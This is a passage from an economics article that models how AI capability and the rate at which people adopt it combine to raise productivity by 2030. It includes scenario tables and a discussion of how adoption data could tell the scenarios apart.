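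Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios, is closer to Moll and Imas than the extreme figures suggest. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

### How much depends on application work

The scenarios change AI's abilities and people's use of them at the same time, so they do not show how much each matters. The table below uses the productivity formula to separate the two. It pairs each scenario's assumptions about what AI can do with each scenario's assumption about how often people use it, and gives the approximate rise in productivity by 2030 for each pair.

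| AI's reach and gain per use | People use it 20% of the time | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Extreme | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

With extremely capable AI and slow adoption, productivity rises by 4.8 per cent, a third of the gain with fast adoption. With modest AI and fast adoption, it rises by only 2.2 per cent. Moving from slow to fast adoption adds 1.4 points when AI is modest and 9.6 points when it is extremely capable, so capability and adoption are complements, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

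The table gives more weight to AI's abilities than to adoption, but part of what it counts as ability is application work. Korinek and colleagues start with a gain of between 35 and 57 per cent on each use of AI, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude implies that AI raises productivity nearly fivefold on the same kind of task. Some of this gap may come from flaws in the estimate. The rest presumably reflects the work of checking the answer and fitting it into the rest of the job after the conversation ends. In the extreme scenario, the gain per use rises to 123 per cent by 2030, which could come from better models or from firms reorganising their work.

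Moll and Imas therefore disagree with forecasters of very rapid growth mainly about what happens outside AI companies. They can accept nearly everything the forecasters predict about AI models and still expect single-digit growth, because firms may adopt AI slowly and people may spend more of their money on things AI cannot make.

We should learn fairly soon how quickly people are adopting AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10 per cent of the work it could do. This is lower than the share of firms that use AI, because most of those firms use it for only a few tasks. Each scenario assumes that use then follows an S-shaped curve, so we can calculate the share of work for each year between mid-2026 and the end of the scenario.

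| Share of the work within AI's reach for which people use it | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mid-2027 | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Mid-2028 | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| Start of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Surveys of AI use disagree so much that the scenarios are hard to tell apart in 2027, but by mid-2028 use in the extreme scenario is more than twice as high as in the modest one. If models have improved enormously by then and people still use them for only 15 per cent of the work they could do, slow application work will be the most likely reason for weak growth. If people use them for close to a third of that work and growth is still weak, it will be more likely that each use brings little gain or that people are spending their money elsewhere.
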